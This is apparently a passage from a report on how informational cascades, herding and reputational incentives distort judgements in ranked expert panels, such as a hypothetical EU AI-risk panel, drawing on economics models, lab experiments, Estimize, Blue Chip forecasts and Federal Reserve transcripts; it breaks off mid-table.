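A panel with no ranking and no famous leader can still lose most of what its members know if they speak in turn and hear each other's conclusions without the evidence behind them. Economists described this problem in two separate models in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The second is easier to follow person by person.

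### How a cascade starts

Suppose panel members say in turn whether a new AI model can break into a certain kind of network. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each member has private information, such as the result of a test she ran, which points to the right answer 60% of the time. Everybody knows this figure and hears all the earlier answers. A member who finds yes and no equally likely tosses a coin.

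The first member gives the answer her information points to, so the second member can work out what her information was. If his own information agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. The table shows the possibilities when the right answer is yes.

| First member's information | Second member's information | Probability | What they say |
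|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.36 | Yes, yes |
| Yes | No | 0.24 | Half the time yes, yes; otherwise yes, no |
| No | Yes | 0.24 | Half the time no, no; otherwise no, yes |
| No | No | 0.16 | No, no |

The panel therefore hears two yeses with probability 0.48, two noes with probability 0.28 and one of each with probability 0.24.

A third member who has heard two yeses knows that the first member's information pointed to yes and that the second's probably did. She puts the chance that yes is right at 63%. If her own information points to no, that chance drops to 53%, so she still says yes. Everybody knows she would have said yes either way, so the fourth member learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he also says yes, and so does everybody after him.

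If the first two members disagree, their answers cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. After eight members, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.3%. In the long run, the panel settles on the right answer with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%. A sealed majority vote of nine such members would be right 73% of the time.

Each member behaves sensibly, since 63% is better than the 60% she would manage alone. But the panel's answer depends heavily on who speaks first. If the first two members' information points to no and the other seven members' points to yes, all nine will say no.

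### When a known expert speaks first

Now suppose the first speaker is right 70% of the time and everybody knows it because the panel has published a ranking. If she says yes, the second member puts the chance that yes is correct at 70%. Contrary information of his own would only lower that to 61%, so he says yes whatever he knows, and so does everybody else. The panel is unanimous and right 70% of the time. The same nine people would have been right 75.7% of the time if they had cast sealed votes.

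Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if the best-informed person speaks first, everybody follows her, however small her advantage. If she is right 61% of the time and the others 60%, the panel is right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when all members are equally accurate. The panel does better, at about 66%, if she is right only 59% of the time, because the second member then trusts his own information more than her answer and reveals it.

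A chair who circulates a draft opinion under a silence procedure has in effect spoken first. A secretariat could also start a cascade by opening the meeting with one published test result, if everyone considers it slightly more reliable than their own information.

### Why cascades break easily

Once a cascade has begun, more agreement adds no evidence. An official who hears 30 members in a row say yes should still think there is only a 63% chance that yes is right, because all the evidence came from the first two and the rest would have said yes regardless of what they knew.

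A small piece of news can therefore change the panel's mind. Suppose somebody publishes a test result after those 30 answers that points to no and is about as reliable as one member's information. The chance that yes is correct falls to 53%. The next member will now say no if her own information points to no, so her answer again reveals what she knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a result slightly less reliable than one member's information is enough.

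Merely suspecting that the facts have changed can have the same effect. AI developers often update their models, so a panel might wonder whether its earlier answers still apply. By one calculation, if all the members thought there was a 25% chance that an update had made yes and no equally likely again, the next member would go back to relying on her own information.

Fragile agreement can help a panel that has settled on the wrong answer. But officials may take 30 identical answers for strong evidence, act on them, and then see the panel reverse itself because of one modest test.

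### Probabilities and reasons instead of yes or no

The cascade depends on members answering only yes or no. If they state probabilities instead, the others can infer what each of them knows. In the example with equal members, the first would put the chance of yes at 60%, and the second would put it at 69% if his information agreed. A third member whose information pointed the other way would say 60%, whereas she would have said yes if she could answer only yes or no. Everybody could then tell that her evidence pointed to no, and the last speaker's probability would reflect what all nine members knew.

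In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) warn that people need a fine enough scale for their answers to reveal what they know. They consider people whose information is right 70% of the time and who lose points according to the square of their error, as with a Brier score. If people can only say 0% or 100%, the first person follows her information and loses 0.3 points on average. If they can also say 50%, she does better to say that whatever she knows, because she then always loses 0.25. The next person learns nothing from her answer and does the same, as does everyone after. A panel that rates risks as low, medium or high could end up with a unanimous "medium" that reveals nothing about what its members know.

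These people do much better with five possible answers. But when their information is right only 51% of the time, even 49 possible answers are no better than three. On hard questions about AI, where each member's evidence is weak, a panel should probably let members state any probability.

Letting people answer on a fine scale doesn't prevent herding if only an exact answer is rewarded. In Banerjee's model, people choose any number between 0 and 1 and are rewarded only if they match the true value exactly. Some people have information that is either exactly right or worthless, and they don't know which. An earlier speaker's number might be exactly right, so copying it is better than choosing a number close to it. As a result, people can all settle on the same wrong number. Experts who get credit only for naming the right year of an AI milestone have a similar reason to copy.

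Sharing reasons can be even better than sharing probabilities. In the model, people eventually reach the right answer if there are enough of them and they can see everyone's information, not just everyone's answers. A member who says "I think yes, because the AI got through this firewall twice" lets her colleagues judge the test. They can also notice when two members are relying on the same test, which they couldn't tell from two probabilities.

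### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model with volunteers in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. People guessed in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Each person privately saw one draw, heard the earlier guesses and was paid for a correct answer. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the early guesses gave people a reason to follow.

However, people followed less than the theory predicts. According to Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Anderson and Holt's volunteers whose draw contradicted the cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it, presumably by mistake.

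Goeree and colleagues ran longer sequences of 20 or 40 people, whose information was right either 56% or 67% of the time. In theory, a cascade should almost always form in sequences this long and last to the end. Only 8 of their 116 sequences of 40 people contained a cascade that lasted. One careless answer is enough to end a cascade, but in 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had information that contradicted it. When a cascade collapsed and another formed on the opposite answer, the change was usually from the wrong answer to the right one.

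Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their volunteers' choices much better than the calculation the theory assumes. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added versions in which people were rewarded based on the majority's decision or for agreeing with others. They also observed substantial cascades.

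These results are fairly encouraging for a panel, because people who trust themselves a little too much reveal information that the others can use. They also suggest how an official should interpret a nearly unanimous vote. Suppose the 70% leader speaks first and the eight others then vote against her at Anderson and Holt's rates: 25% of the time if their information contradicts her, and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If nobody votes against her, there is a 77% chance that she is right. The chance falls to 57% if three people vote against her, and to 49% if four do, even though she has then won the vote by five to four.

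These figures are rough because they assume that the objectors ignore one another. The volunteers were also following strangers' guesses about urns, and their information was equally reliable. Members of an AI panel who know that the first speaker is ranked highest have more reason to follow her, and may object less often.

### Whether influence harms a group

In a cascade, people answer in sequence and learn from earlier answers. Researchers have also studied groups whose members all give an estimate, see other people's estimates and then revise, without learning who has been accurate in the past. In the best-known of these experiments, which Lorenz and colleagues ran in 2011 and Madirolas and de Polavieja later reanalysed, the answers moved closer together without getting more accurate. Many readers therefore concluded that groups are wise only if their members don't influence each other.

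Becker (2018) disagrees in his thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which includes an experiment he published with Brackbill and Centola in 2017. Volunteers answered questions such as how many gumballs were in a jar, saw some other people's answers and revised their own. A control group revised without seeing others' answers. When everybody was connected to the same number of people, influence made the group's average more accurate. When a few people were connected to many more than the rest, the effect depended on whether those few were accurate.

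Equal influence can improve a group's estimate when the people who are most wrong move the most. For example, three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they say 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If each then moves halfway to the average, their estimates become 115, 130 and 145. The spread narrows but the average stays at 130, much as in Lorenz's experiment. If the accurate person is confident and stays at 100 while the others still move halfway, the average drops to 125.

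The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Influence helps if accurate people hold firm and everybody has about equal influence, and it does little if everybody moves by the same amount. Publishing a ranking deliberately makes influence unequal, so Becker's favourable result doesn't apply to a ranked panel. The panel would fall under his other case, in which the outcome depends on the people at the centre.

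### The Estimize experiment

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied users of the site. About a third were financial professionals, and many others were students or worked in other industries. Before making a forecast, users could open a page showing everyone else's forecasts and their average.

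Da and Huang first studied 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015. Users who had opened the page made slightly more accurate individual forecasts than those who hadn't, but the average forecast of those who hadn't was more accurate 59% of the time. This could be because the people who chose to open the page knew less in the first place.

They therefore ran an experiment with the company in 2015. The website hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users, who could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. The researchers paired each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by another user who could see everything. The blind forecasts were individually a little worse, by about a fifth of a cent per share, but their average was more accurate in 62 of 103 cases. If the two methods had been equally good, a result at least that lopsided would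 occur by luck about 2% of the time.

A forecaster who follows an earlier one can improve her own forecast but make the group's average worse. In an invented example, a company is going to earn 100 cents. The first forecaster says 90 and the second, on her own, would say 112. Their average is 101, which is off by 1. If she sees his forecast and moves halfway towards it, she says 101 and is off by 1 instead of 12. But the average of the two is now 95.5, which is off by 4.5, because her error no longer cancels his.

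The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread (the average squared distance from their mean). Seeing others' forecasts reduces both the individual errors and the spread. On Estimize, the loss of spread usually outweighed the gain in individual accuracy, making the average forecast less accurate.

The benefit was small, however. In a pilot with 13 companies, the blind users could see everyone's forecasts right after making their own, and could then revise. Their original average was more accurate than their revised average for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But most of those ten differences were under half a cent. The revised average was 2.9 cents more accurate for the drug company Gilead, which offset nearly all the gains and left the two averages almost equally accurate overall.

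Estimize was convinced anyway and began hiding forecasts from all users in November 2015. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's for 57% of announcements before the experiment and 64% in the year after the switch, though other things may have changed in that time. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Da and Huang also looked at influential users, whom they identified mainly by how often others viewed their forecasts. Users relied less on their own information when several influential users had already made a forecast, and influential users' early mistakes tended to survive in the final average. It is unclear whether these users deserved their influence, because Da and Huang write in one place that they were no more accurate than others and in another that they were more accurate.

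Much of this should carry over to a panel whose secretariat averages its members' estimates, because the arithmetic is the same. But a panel of 60 who have read the same papers has less private information to lose than a crowd that includes companies' employees and customers. If an official will listen to only one member, that member should see everybody else's forecasts first, because seeing them makes her own more accurate.

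### Who should speak first

A panel that has to speak in turn could start with its least expert members, so that nobody has to contradict an expert. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, the lesser judges spoke first in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, asked whether this is the best rule. The members in their model want to look well informed, but they speak just as they would if they only wanted the right answer.

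Putting the less expert members first works with two members but can fail with four. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, the members' information is right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose the two weakest speak first and both say yes. Yes now has a 75% chance of being right, which is just too high for the 74% member to overturn, so he says yes whatever he knows. If the 83% member then says no, the official should go with her, because the third member's yes carried no information and she outweighs the first two.

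But the 74% member's information may have pointed to yes, in which case the three together outweigh the 83% member and yes is the better answer. The panel can fix this by letting her speak third. When she says no, the balance favours no only slightly, so the 74% member's information can still reverse it, and he says what he knows. This panel is right 83.3% of the time when members speak from least to most expert, the same as its best member alone, and 85.3% of the time when the last two swap places.

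In larger panels, there may be no speaking order that reveals what every member knows. If five members are about equally good, any two who agree outweigh any other single member. Once the first two say yes, the other three say yes too, even if all three have information pointing to no. Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct a five-member panel whose decisions get worse when one member becomes better informed, even if the chair then chooses the best new order.

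The nine advisers face the same problem. In the table, the official knows how accurate each adviser is and correctly weighs what they say. An adviser who is torn gives the answer her own information supports.

| How the nine advisers answer | How often the official is right |
|---|---|
| The 70% leader speaks first | 70% |
| The leader speaks last | 70% |
| The leader speaks fifth | 74% |
| Sealed votes, counted equally | 75.7% |

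When the leader speaks last, the other eight have usually started a cascade among themselves. At most two of their answers carry any weight, and two 60% advisers do not quite outweigh her, so the official always follows her. Her best position is fifth, but even that is worse than a sealed vote.

To choose the order, the chair also has to know how expert each member is. A ranking based on a few dozen questions can't distinguish a member who is 74% accurate from one who is 75% accurate, which is the kind of difference that decided the four-member example.

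Sealed answers avoid these problems if yes and no start out about equally likely. But Ottaviani and Sørensen found that open debate can do better when one answer starts out more likely. Suppose everybody thinks there is a 65% chance that a model is safe. A 60% member will say "safe" in a sealed vote even if her information points to danger, because it is too weak to change her mind. If a 70% member speaks first and says "dangerous", the chance that the model is safe falls to 44%. The 60% member's answer now depends on her own information, so it reveals what she knows. A sealed ballot that asked for probabilities would also have revealed this if she answered honestly.

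Open debate can also do better than a sealed vote when members know how good their own information is. In that version of the model, a second speaker with weak information sometimes agrees with the first to avoid looking ignorant, while one with strong information always says what she knows. A second speaker who contradicts the first is therefore more likely to have strong information, and the official should give her objection more weight than the same answer in a sealed vote.

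## How being ranked changes what experts say

The speakers in a cascade only want the right answer, or at least speak as if they do. Members of a ranked panel also have their rank to consider. The Brier score rewards honesty only if an expert cares about nothing but her average score. Once the score is public, she may care more about looking competent, keeping her seat on the panel or finishing first, and each of these can give her a reason to state a view she doesn't hold. Depending on which she wants, she may shift her stated view towards her colleagues' views or away from them.

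### Moving towards the expected view

Suppose most people expect AI agents to manage 10-hour software tasks by the end of next year, but an expert has private information that points to 20 hours. She considers the two estimates equally reliable, so her honest forecast is 15. Her audience knows she weighs them equally, so they would infer from a forecast of 15 that her information pointed to 20. Once the real figure is known, they will judge her by how close her information was to it. She expects the real figure to be about 15, so she wants them to think her information pointed to 15. To give that impression, she has to forecast 12.5, halfway between 10 and 15.

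Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, explain why shading forecasts doesn't work for long. If the audience expects a forecaster to shade her forecasts, it will correct for the shading, and she will have a reason to shade them further. In the end she can credibly say whether her information is above or below the general expectation, but not how far. The Economist once reported that a group of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well, and Marinovic and colleagues suggest this was because the dustmen had no reputation to protect.

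Scharfstein and Stein described a more extreme case in 1990. Two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment, and both want to look able. Able managers tend to get the same information, while less able ones get only noise. If the second manager contradicts the first, observers suspect that at least one of them is less able. If both make the same mistake, it looks more like bad luck. The second manager therefore copies the first regardless of his own information. He may do so even when he thinks the first is wrong, whereas in a cascade he would copy the first because the first was probably right.

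In both models, experts don't know how good they are. Experts who do know can gain by exaggerating, because a bold forecast suggests confidence in one's own information. Members would learn something about their own ability from published track records, so publishing them might make the highly ranked bolder.

In studies of financial analysts, those with less than three years' experience stay closer to the consensus than their more experienced colleagues, and several studies found that analysts with good past results herd less. On an AI panel, newcomers and people with mediocre scores would probably be the most cautious about departing from the consensus.

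### Trying to finish first

The top-ranked expert also gets most of the attention. This changes the best strategy for an expert who wants to come first, because she only has to beat the others and doesn't need a good score on average.

Suppose nine panel members have read the same evidence and believe that each of ten independent events has a 60% chance of happening. If they all say 60%, they tie, and each has one chance in nine of winning the tie-break. If one of them instead says 65% every time, she gains on the others when an event happens and loses more when it doesn't. She comes first if at least seven of the ten events happen, which has a 38% chance.

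An expert who is far ahead has the opposite reason to be dishonest. Suppose she knows that each of the ten events has an 80% chance, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she says 80%, at least seven events have to happen for her to come first, but if she says 65%, six are enough.

| Who she is | What she says | Expected Brier score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of nine equals who all believe 60% | 60% (honest) | 0.2400 | 11% |
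| | 65% | 0.2425 | 38% |
| A leader who knows the chance is 80% | 80% (honest) | 0.1600 | 88% |
| | 65% | 0.1825 | 97% |

In both cases the honest answer gives the best expected Brier score but not the best chance of winning.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled experts who care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival, and found that such experts typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warned more generally that winner-take-all contests encourage forecasters to take big risks. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, added that a leader can hedge, and compared her to a sports team that slows the game down when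 it is ahead, while the losing team tries long shots.

Aldous had written that honesty is the best policy in the long run. Monroe and colleagues proved that this can be false, since a leader who is far enough ahead does better by hedging, however many questions there are. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because with 100 questions the leader in the example would win more than 99.9% of the time by being honest and so would have little reason to hedge. The nine equals have more reason to distort their forecasts. If all of them are honest, each still has one chance in nine with 100 questions, but a member who says 61% instead of 60% while the others stay honest has about a 46% chance. The others can make the same small change, and then she has to move further from her honest forecast to stand out.

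Monroe and colleagues found that two rivals would be nearly honest if each thought she had a real chance of winning and was unsure enough about the events and the other's forecasts. The researchers expect that in real contests, where several good forecasters compete, even the good ones will exaggerate, as some winners have admitted doing. They suggest that organisers reveal less about the standings, because contestants distort their forecasts most when they know they are far ahead or far behind.

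### Disagreement among people who agree

People who all believe the same thing can appear deeply divided if each of them wants to stand out. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers value both accuracy and the publicity that comes from being the one who was right. That publicity is worth less if many forecasters share it.

Suppose 60 economists agree that next year's growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. If they care only about publicity, 30 of them will predict 2%, 18 will predict 3% and 12 will predict 1%. Nobody gains by switching, because all 60 have the same expected share of the publicity. The spread of forecasts matches the probabilities, but it doesn't reflect any difference of opinion.

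Laster and colleagues tested whether wanting publicity moves forecasters away from the average forecast. They used Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that names the firm behind each forecast and honours the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Their data covered 1,197 forecasts of the next year's growth, made each December from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who need publicity to find clients, were typically 0.82 percentage points from the newsletter's average, compared with 0.37 for industrial companies, which mostly use forecasts for their own planning. The type of employer explained about a tenth of the variation in distance from the average. An attempt to reproduce the pattern with newer data failed, so the incentives may have changed.

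Marinovic and colleagues tested whether the wish to win or the wish to look sound had more influence on 1,318 forecasts of US growth that Business Week published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters who cared only about accuracy would have put about 13% of the weight on their private information and the rest on what everybody knew. The real forecasters put 27% on their private information. The wish to win seems to have been stronger in this group, but forecasters who were overconfident or started from different beliefs would produce the same pattern.

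Exaggeration also harms a panel's average forecast less than its members' individual forecasts. With the same 10-hour and 20-hour tasks as before, suppose nine members each have separate private information, which is as reliable as the public expectation of 10 hours and averages 20 hours across the panel. Each member weights the two equally, so their honest forecasts average 15 hours. The best estimate is 19, because it gives equal weight to the public expectation and each of the nine pieces of private information. The panel's average is lower because every member's forecast includes the public expectation. If members exaggerate by giving their private information 75% of the weight, the average rises to 17.5. If they all shade towards the public view, as in the first example, it falls to 12.5.

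For a secretariat that averages its members' forecasts, members who want to look sound are a bigger problem than members who want to win. Those who want to win exaggerate, but averaging offsets their exaggerations. An official who listens only to the top-ranked member doesn't get this benefit.

### The Blue Chip forecasters converge

The same newsletter shows what may happen when the urge to stand out weakens. *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* (Ferderer and Freedman, 2016) compares the newsletter's growth forecasts for 1977–1993 with those for 1994–2011. Using forecasts made at most 18 months before the end of the forecast year, it compares the newsletter's average with a naive forecast that growth would be the same as the year before.

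| Forecasts made 18 months ahead | 1977–1993 | 1994–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (variance of the forecasts) | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Typical error of the average forecast (percentage points) | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Typical error of the naive forecast (percentage points) | 2.08 | 1.51 |
| Advantage of the average over the naive forecast | 46% | 16% |

Disagreement among forecasters fell by 70%, but the error of their average forecast rose slightly. If they had agreed more because the economy was becoming easier to predict, their average should have become more accurate, as the naive forecast did. The range of forecasts was narrowest, at 1.3 percentage points, for 2008, the year of the financial crisis.

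Ferderer and Freedman suggest three causes. Economists' theories had converged, forecasters could share computer models more easily, and the prize had lost its value. From 1981 the most accurate forecaster received a $5,000 award, which the sponsors never raised. Press interest faded in the 1990s, winners began to decline the money in 2009, and the cash prize later ended. One firm, Laurence H. Meyer & Associates, openly shared its model and encouraged others to start from the newsletter's average. It then won twice in three years, which gave its competitors another reason to copy it.

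The evidence is only suggestive. The rise in the average forecast's error is small enough to be due to chance, and the second period includes a crisis that almost nobody predicted. The award is also a doubtful explanation, because it counted only forecasts made each January for that year, while the researchers found that forecasts 18 months or more ahead lost accuracy. Forecasters' use of the same models seems a more plausible explanation. AI panels have a similar problem, since many members rely on the same few benchmarks and trend lines.

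### Herding with probabilities

The economists in the newsletters each gave one number, but panels can ask their members for a whole range of probabilities, and people can herd there too. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (Jia, Keppo and Satopää, 2023) assumes that each expert wants both to be accurate and to give a forecast similar to other people's. In this model, a herding expert moves her central estimate towards public information and also widens her range, because a wide range is less likely to look badly wrong compared with the others'.

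Suppose public reports point to 60 serious AI incidents next year, while an expert's own information points to 50 and is twice as reliable as the reports. The strength of herding is the share of her effort she spends on being similar to other experts.

| Strength of herding | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 40 to 67 |
| 19% | 54 | 39 to 69 |
| 75% | 57 | 36 to 77 |

The 75% figure comes from an example Satopää and colleagues use to illustrate the model. The 19% is the average they estimated from surveys in which the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia ask forecasters for probabilities. At that level, herding barely changes the forecast. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, dropped sharply during the financial crisis and rose again until 2019.

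The model doesn't explain why experts want to be similar, and it doesn't always describe them well. On European survey data not used to fit it, the model did better than a version without herding in only 45% of the forecasting tasks, but in 79% of those where it estimated strong herding (above 30%). Wide ranges also look like modesty, so an official who saw 40 members agree on a central estimate and give cautious ranges might think well of their judgement, even though some of the caution was only an attempt not to stand out.

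### Why committees present a united front

The experts discussed so far each defend their own forecast. Members of a committee are also responsible for a joint decision, and outsiders often judge them by it. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) describes and tests a model of such a committee that Visser and Swank built in 2007.

Two members decide whether to go ahead with a risky project. An able member always gets the right information about it, while a less able member's information is no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the members, knows who is able. They tell each other honestly what they have found. The project is worth the risk only if both find in its favour, so they should reject it if they disagree.

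Suppose outsiders think each of a committee's two members has a 50% chance of being able. If they learn that the two agreed, that chance rises to 60%. If they learn that the two disagreed, it falls to 33%, because two able people would never disagree. Members who care about their reputations therefore want to hide any disagreement, and give outsiders the same confident account whether or not they disagreed.

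Committee members who care enough about their reputations will also sometimes go ahead with a project they should reject. Outsiders who see only the decision rate each member at 60% when the committee goes ahead, since that implies agreement, and at 45% when it rejects the project, since that may mean disagreement.

The model relies on the assumption that able people always agree. Able experts on AI often disagree because they have seen different evidence, so a split vote is a poor guide to their competence. But the model's prediction still applies if members believe that ministers and journalists see a split vote as a weakness. Ranking makes this worse if people assume that a member who contradicts the top-ranked colleague must be wrong.

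Theorists disagree about whether publishing each member's vote reduces conformity. The economist Gilat Levy showed in 2007 that members who know how able they are contradict the rest more often when outsiders can see individual votes, because agreeing with everyone doesn't demonstrate their ability. When votes are secret, they lean towards whichever answer the voting rule favours. A qualified alert from the EU panel needs a majority of all members, not only of those who vote, so on this theory secret votes would lean towards issuing none. But members who are unsure of their own ability conform more when outsiders are watching.

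### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on real committees comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the Chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept transcripts of the recordings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them all, and to publish future transcripts after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

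Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested this on 72 meetings he chaired between 1989 and 1997. It examined what members said in discussion as well as their formal votes, in which few ever dissented. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with his interest-rate proposals.

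Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about and how. Meetings became more scripted and more focused on numbers, with less back-and-forth. Since the economy was changing too, they compared new members with experienced ones, who had less left to prove. Each meeting had two main parts, and publication affected newcomers differently in each:

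- When members discussed the state of the economy, for which they could prepare, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before.
- When members discussed what to do about interest rates, newcomers interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers work harder beforehand and conform more in the debate. To compare these effects, they measured how much other members took up topics newcomers had raised. After 1993, newcomers had more influence on what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed. The researchers infer that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

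That inference is weaker than the rest of the study. Colleagues may take up a newcomer's topic because she has prepared better, or because the topic is safe and everyone has the same briefing. Members who expect a transcript can also settle their arguments before the meeting, which would make the official discussion look more harmonious even if nobody had changed their mind.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, used the committee's records from 1970 to 2008 to fit a model in which members vote with their reputations in mind. They estimated how often members recommended the right policy with and without publication. Publication reduced dissent on average, as earlier studies had found, but it also made members more likely to recommend the right policy, because gains in recessions outweighed losses in booms.

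The proposed explanation is that members who usually prefer low or high interest rates hid those leanings once outsiders could read the debates, because they wanted to look competent and unbiased. If so, some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 reflected bias rather than information. Conformity rose among the governors in Washington but fell among the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, who paid more attention to conditions in their own regions. These results depend on a model that sorts every moment into boom or recession and assumes one right policy for each, which is much simpler than real monetary policy or AI risk.

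The committee's votes are still a poor guide to what its members think. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes wide disagreement among members about how costly it would be to bring inflation down, even though they mostly presented a united front. The final decision has historically followed the Chair's preference much more closely than any other member's.

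Unlike members of AI panels, interest-rate setters decide policy themselves, meet regularly for years, and have careers that depend on how people judge their economics. Nobody published scores for them, but the release of their meeting transcripts five years later still changed how they talked. A ranking that appeared every few months would probably have a stronger effect.

### Committees in the laboratory

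Fehrler and Hughes ran an experiment in 2018 on whether committees do better in secret. According to Renes and Visser, they found that openness led to worse decisions. When outsiders could watch, members shared information less freely and became unwilling to change their minds. This differs from the Federal Reserve's problem, since a member who has stated a view in public may stick to it for fear of looking inconsistent.

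Renes and Visser directly tested Visser and Swank's model. Half of their volunteers formed two-person committees, and the other half evaluated how able the members were. In some versions, members earned more if the evaluators thought well of them. In some, members could also tell the evaluators how confident they were in the decision.

The results only partly fit the theory. Evaluators did think better of committees that went ahead with the risky project, but members who were paid for their reputations didn't make distorted decisions more often than members who weren't. Evaluators also gave higher ratings to members who expressed more confidence, although in theory they should ignore such statements. They were partly right to listen, because the statements of about half the members depended on what they knew. Evaluators learned considerably more about members' ability when they heard the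 statements as well as the decisions.

This is mildly good news for a panel that explains its conclusions in public, but members who learn that confidence earns higher ratings have a reason to express more confidence than they feel. The volunteers had no careers at stake and no colleagues to face the next day, so the experiment may understate how much reputation matters on a real panel.

People can also conform without an audience if their incentives encourage it. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places on a map of London, such as where most Korean residents live. Each person answered, sometimes saw the group's average, and answered again. They could win entries to a prize draw either for their own accuracy or for the accuracy of the group's average.

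When participants earned entries for their own accuracy, seeing the average made them move towards it, and the group's answer got worse. The researchers estimated a 99.6% probability that seeing the average increased the group's error. When participants earned entries for the group's accuracy, that probability was only 69%, which is weak evidence of any harm. As on Estimize, copying can help the person who copies and still hurt the average, so only people rewarded for the group's accuracy have a reason not to copy.

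The direct comparison between the two kinds of reward was much less clear, with only a 65% probability that they led to different errors overall. The volunteers in Bazazi and colleagues' experiment also didn't have to beat anybody to win the prize. They herded because a reward for individual accuracy made copying worthwhile, while the economists in Business Week seem to have exaggerated because they were competing.

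### Which incentives produce which distortion

Which way ranking distorts what an expert says depends mostly on what the expert gains and from whom. The table lists the main cases and the strongest evidence for each.

| What the expert wants | What she tends to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To look able, when unsure of her own ability | Stays near the expected view | New analysts; new Federal Reserve members after 1993 |
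| To look able, when sure of her own ability | Exaggerates or contradicts others | Mostly theory |
| To finish first among close rivals | Exaggerates | Business Week and early Blue Chip forecasters |
| To finish first when far ahead | Hedges towards her rivals | Theory only |
| To be accurate herself, when she can see other answers | Copies the group | The London map experiment |
| To make the group accurate | Keeps her own answer | The same experiment, more weakly |
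| To make the committee look competent | Hides disagreement | Federal Reserve debates; mixed laboratory results |

A published ranking of the EU panel's members would create several of these incentives at once. Members would have a reason to exaggerate, because journalists would write about whoever came first, but also a reason to appear sensible, because the Commission chooses who serves another two-year term. Those who run advisory firms or depend on public attention might make bolder forecasts, while junior academics stayed close to the average. The effect would probably also differ by task. A member could give an extreme probability in a scored forecast, hoping for the attention that comes from being the only one who was right, and then keep quiet in the vote on an alert to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong alone.

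If officials knew exactly how far an expert had shaded her forecast, and in which direction, they could work out what she really believed. But they would first need to know each member's motives, which differ and change as the scores come in. A member near the bottom who says there is a 90% chance of a serious incident may have strong evidence, or may be gambling on an extreme forecast to move up, and the ranking makes such a gamble more likely.

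Monroe and colleagues suspect that, given enough questions, the best forecaster still usually comes first, because the distortions are seldom large enough to change who wins. If they are right, a ranking could identify the panel's best forecaster quite reliably while giving officials less honest forecasts from everyone, including her.

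## When dissent improves a panel's judgement

Ranked experts have reasons to hide real disagreements and exaggerate small ones, so officials need a way to tell which disagreements improve a panel's answer. Arithmetic helps a little because, as with the Estimize forecasts, the squared error of a panel's average equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts.

### What spread does for an average

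Suppose three members put the chance of a serious AI incident at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the incident happens.

| Member | Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.537 | 0.047 |

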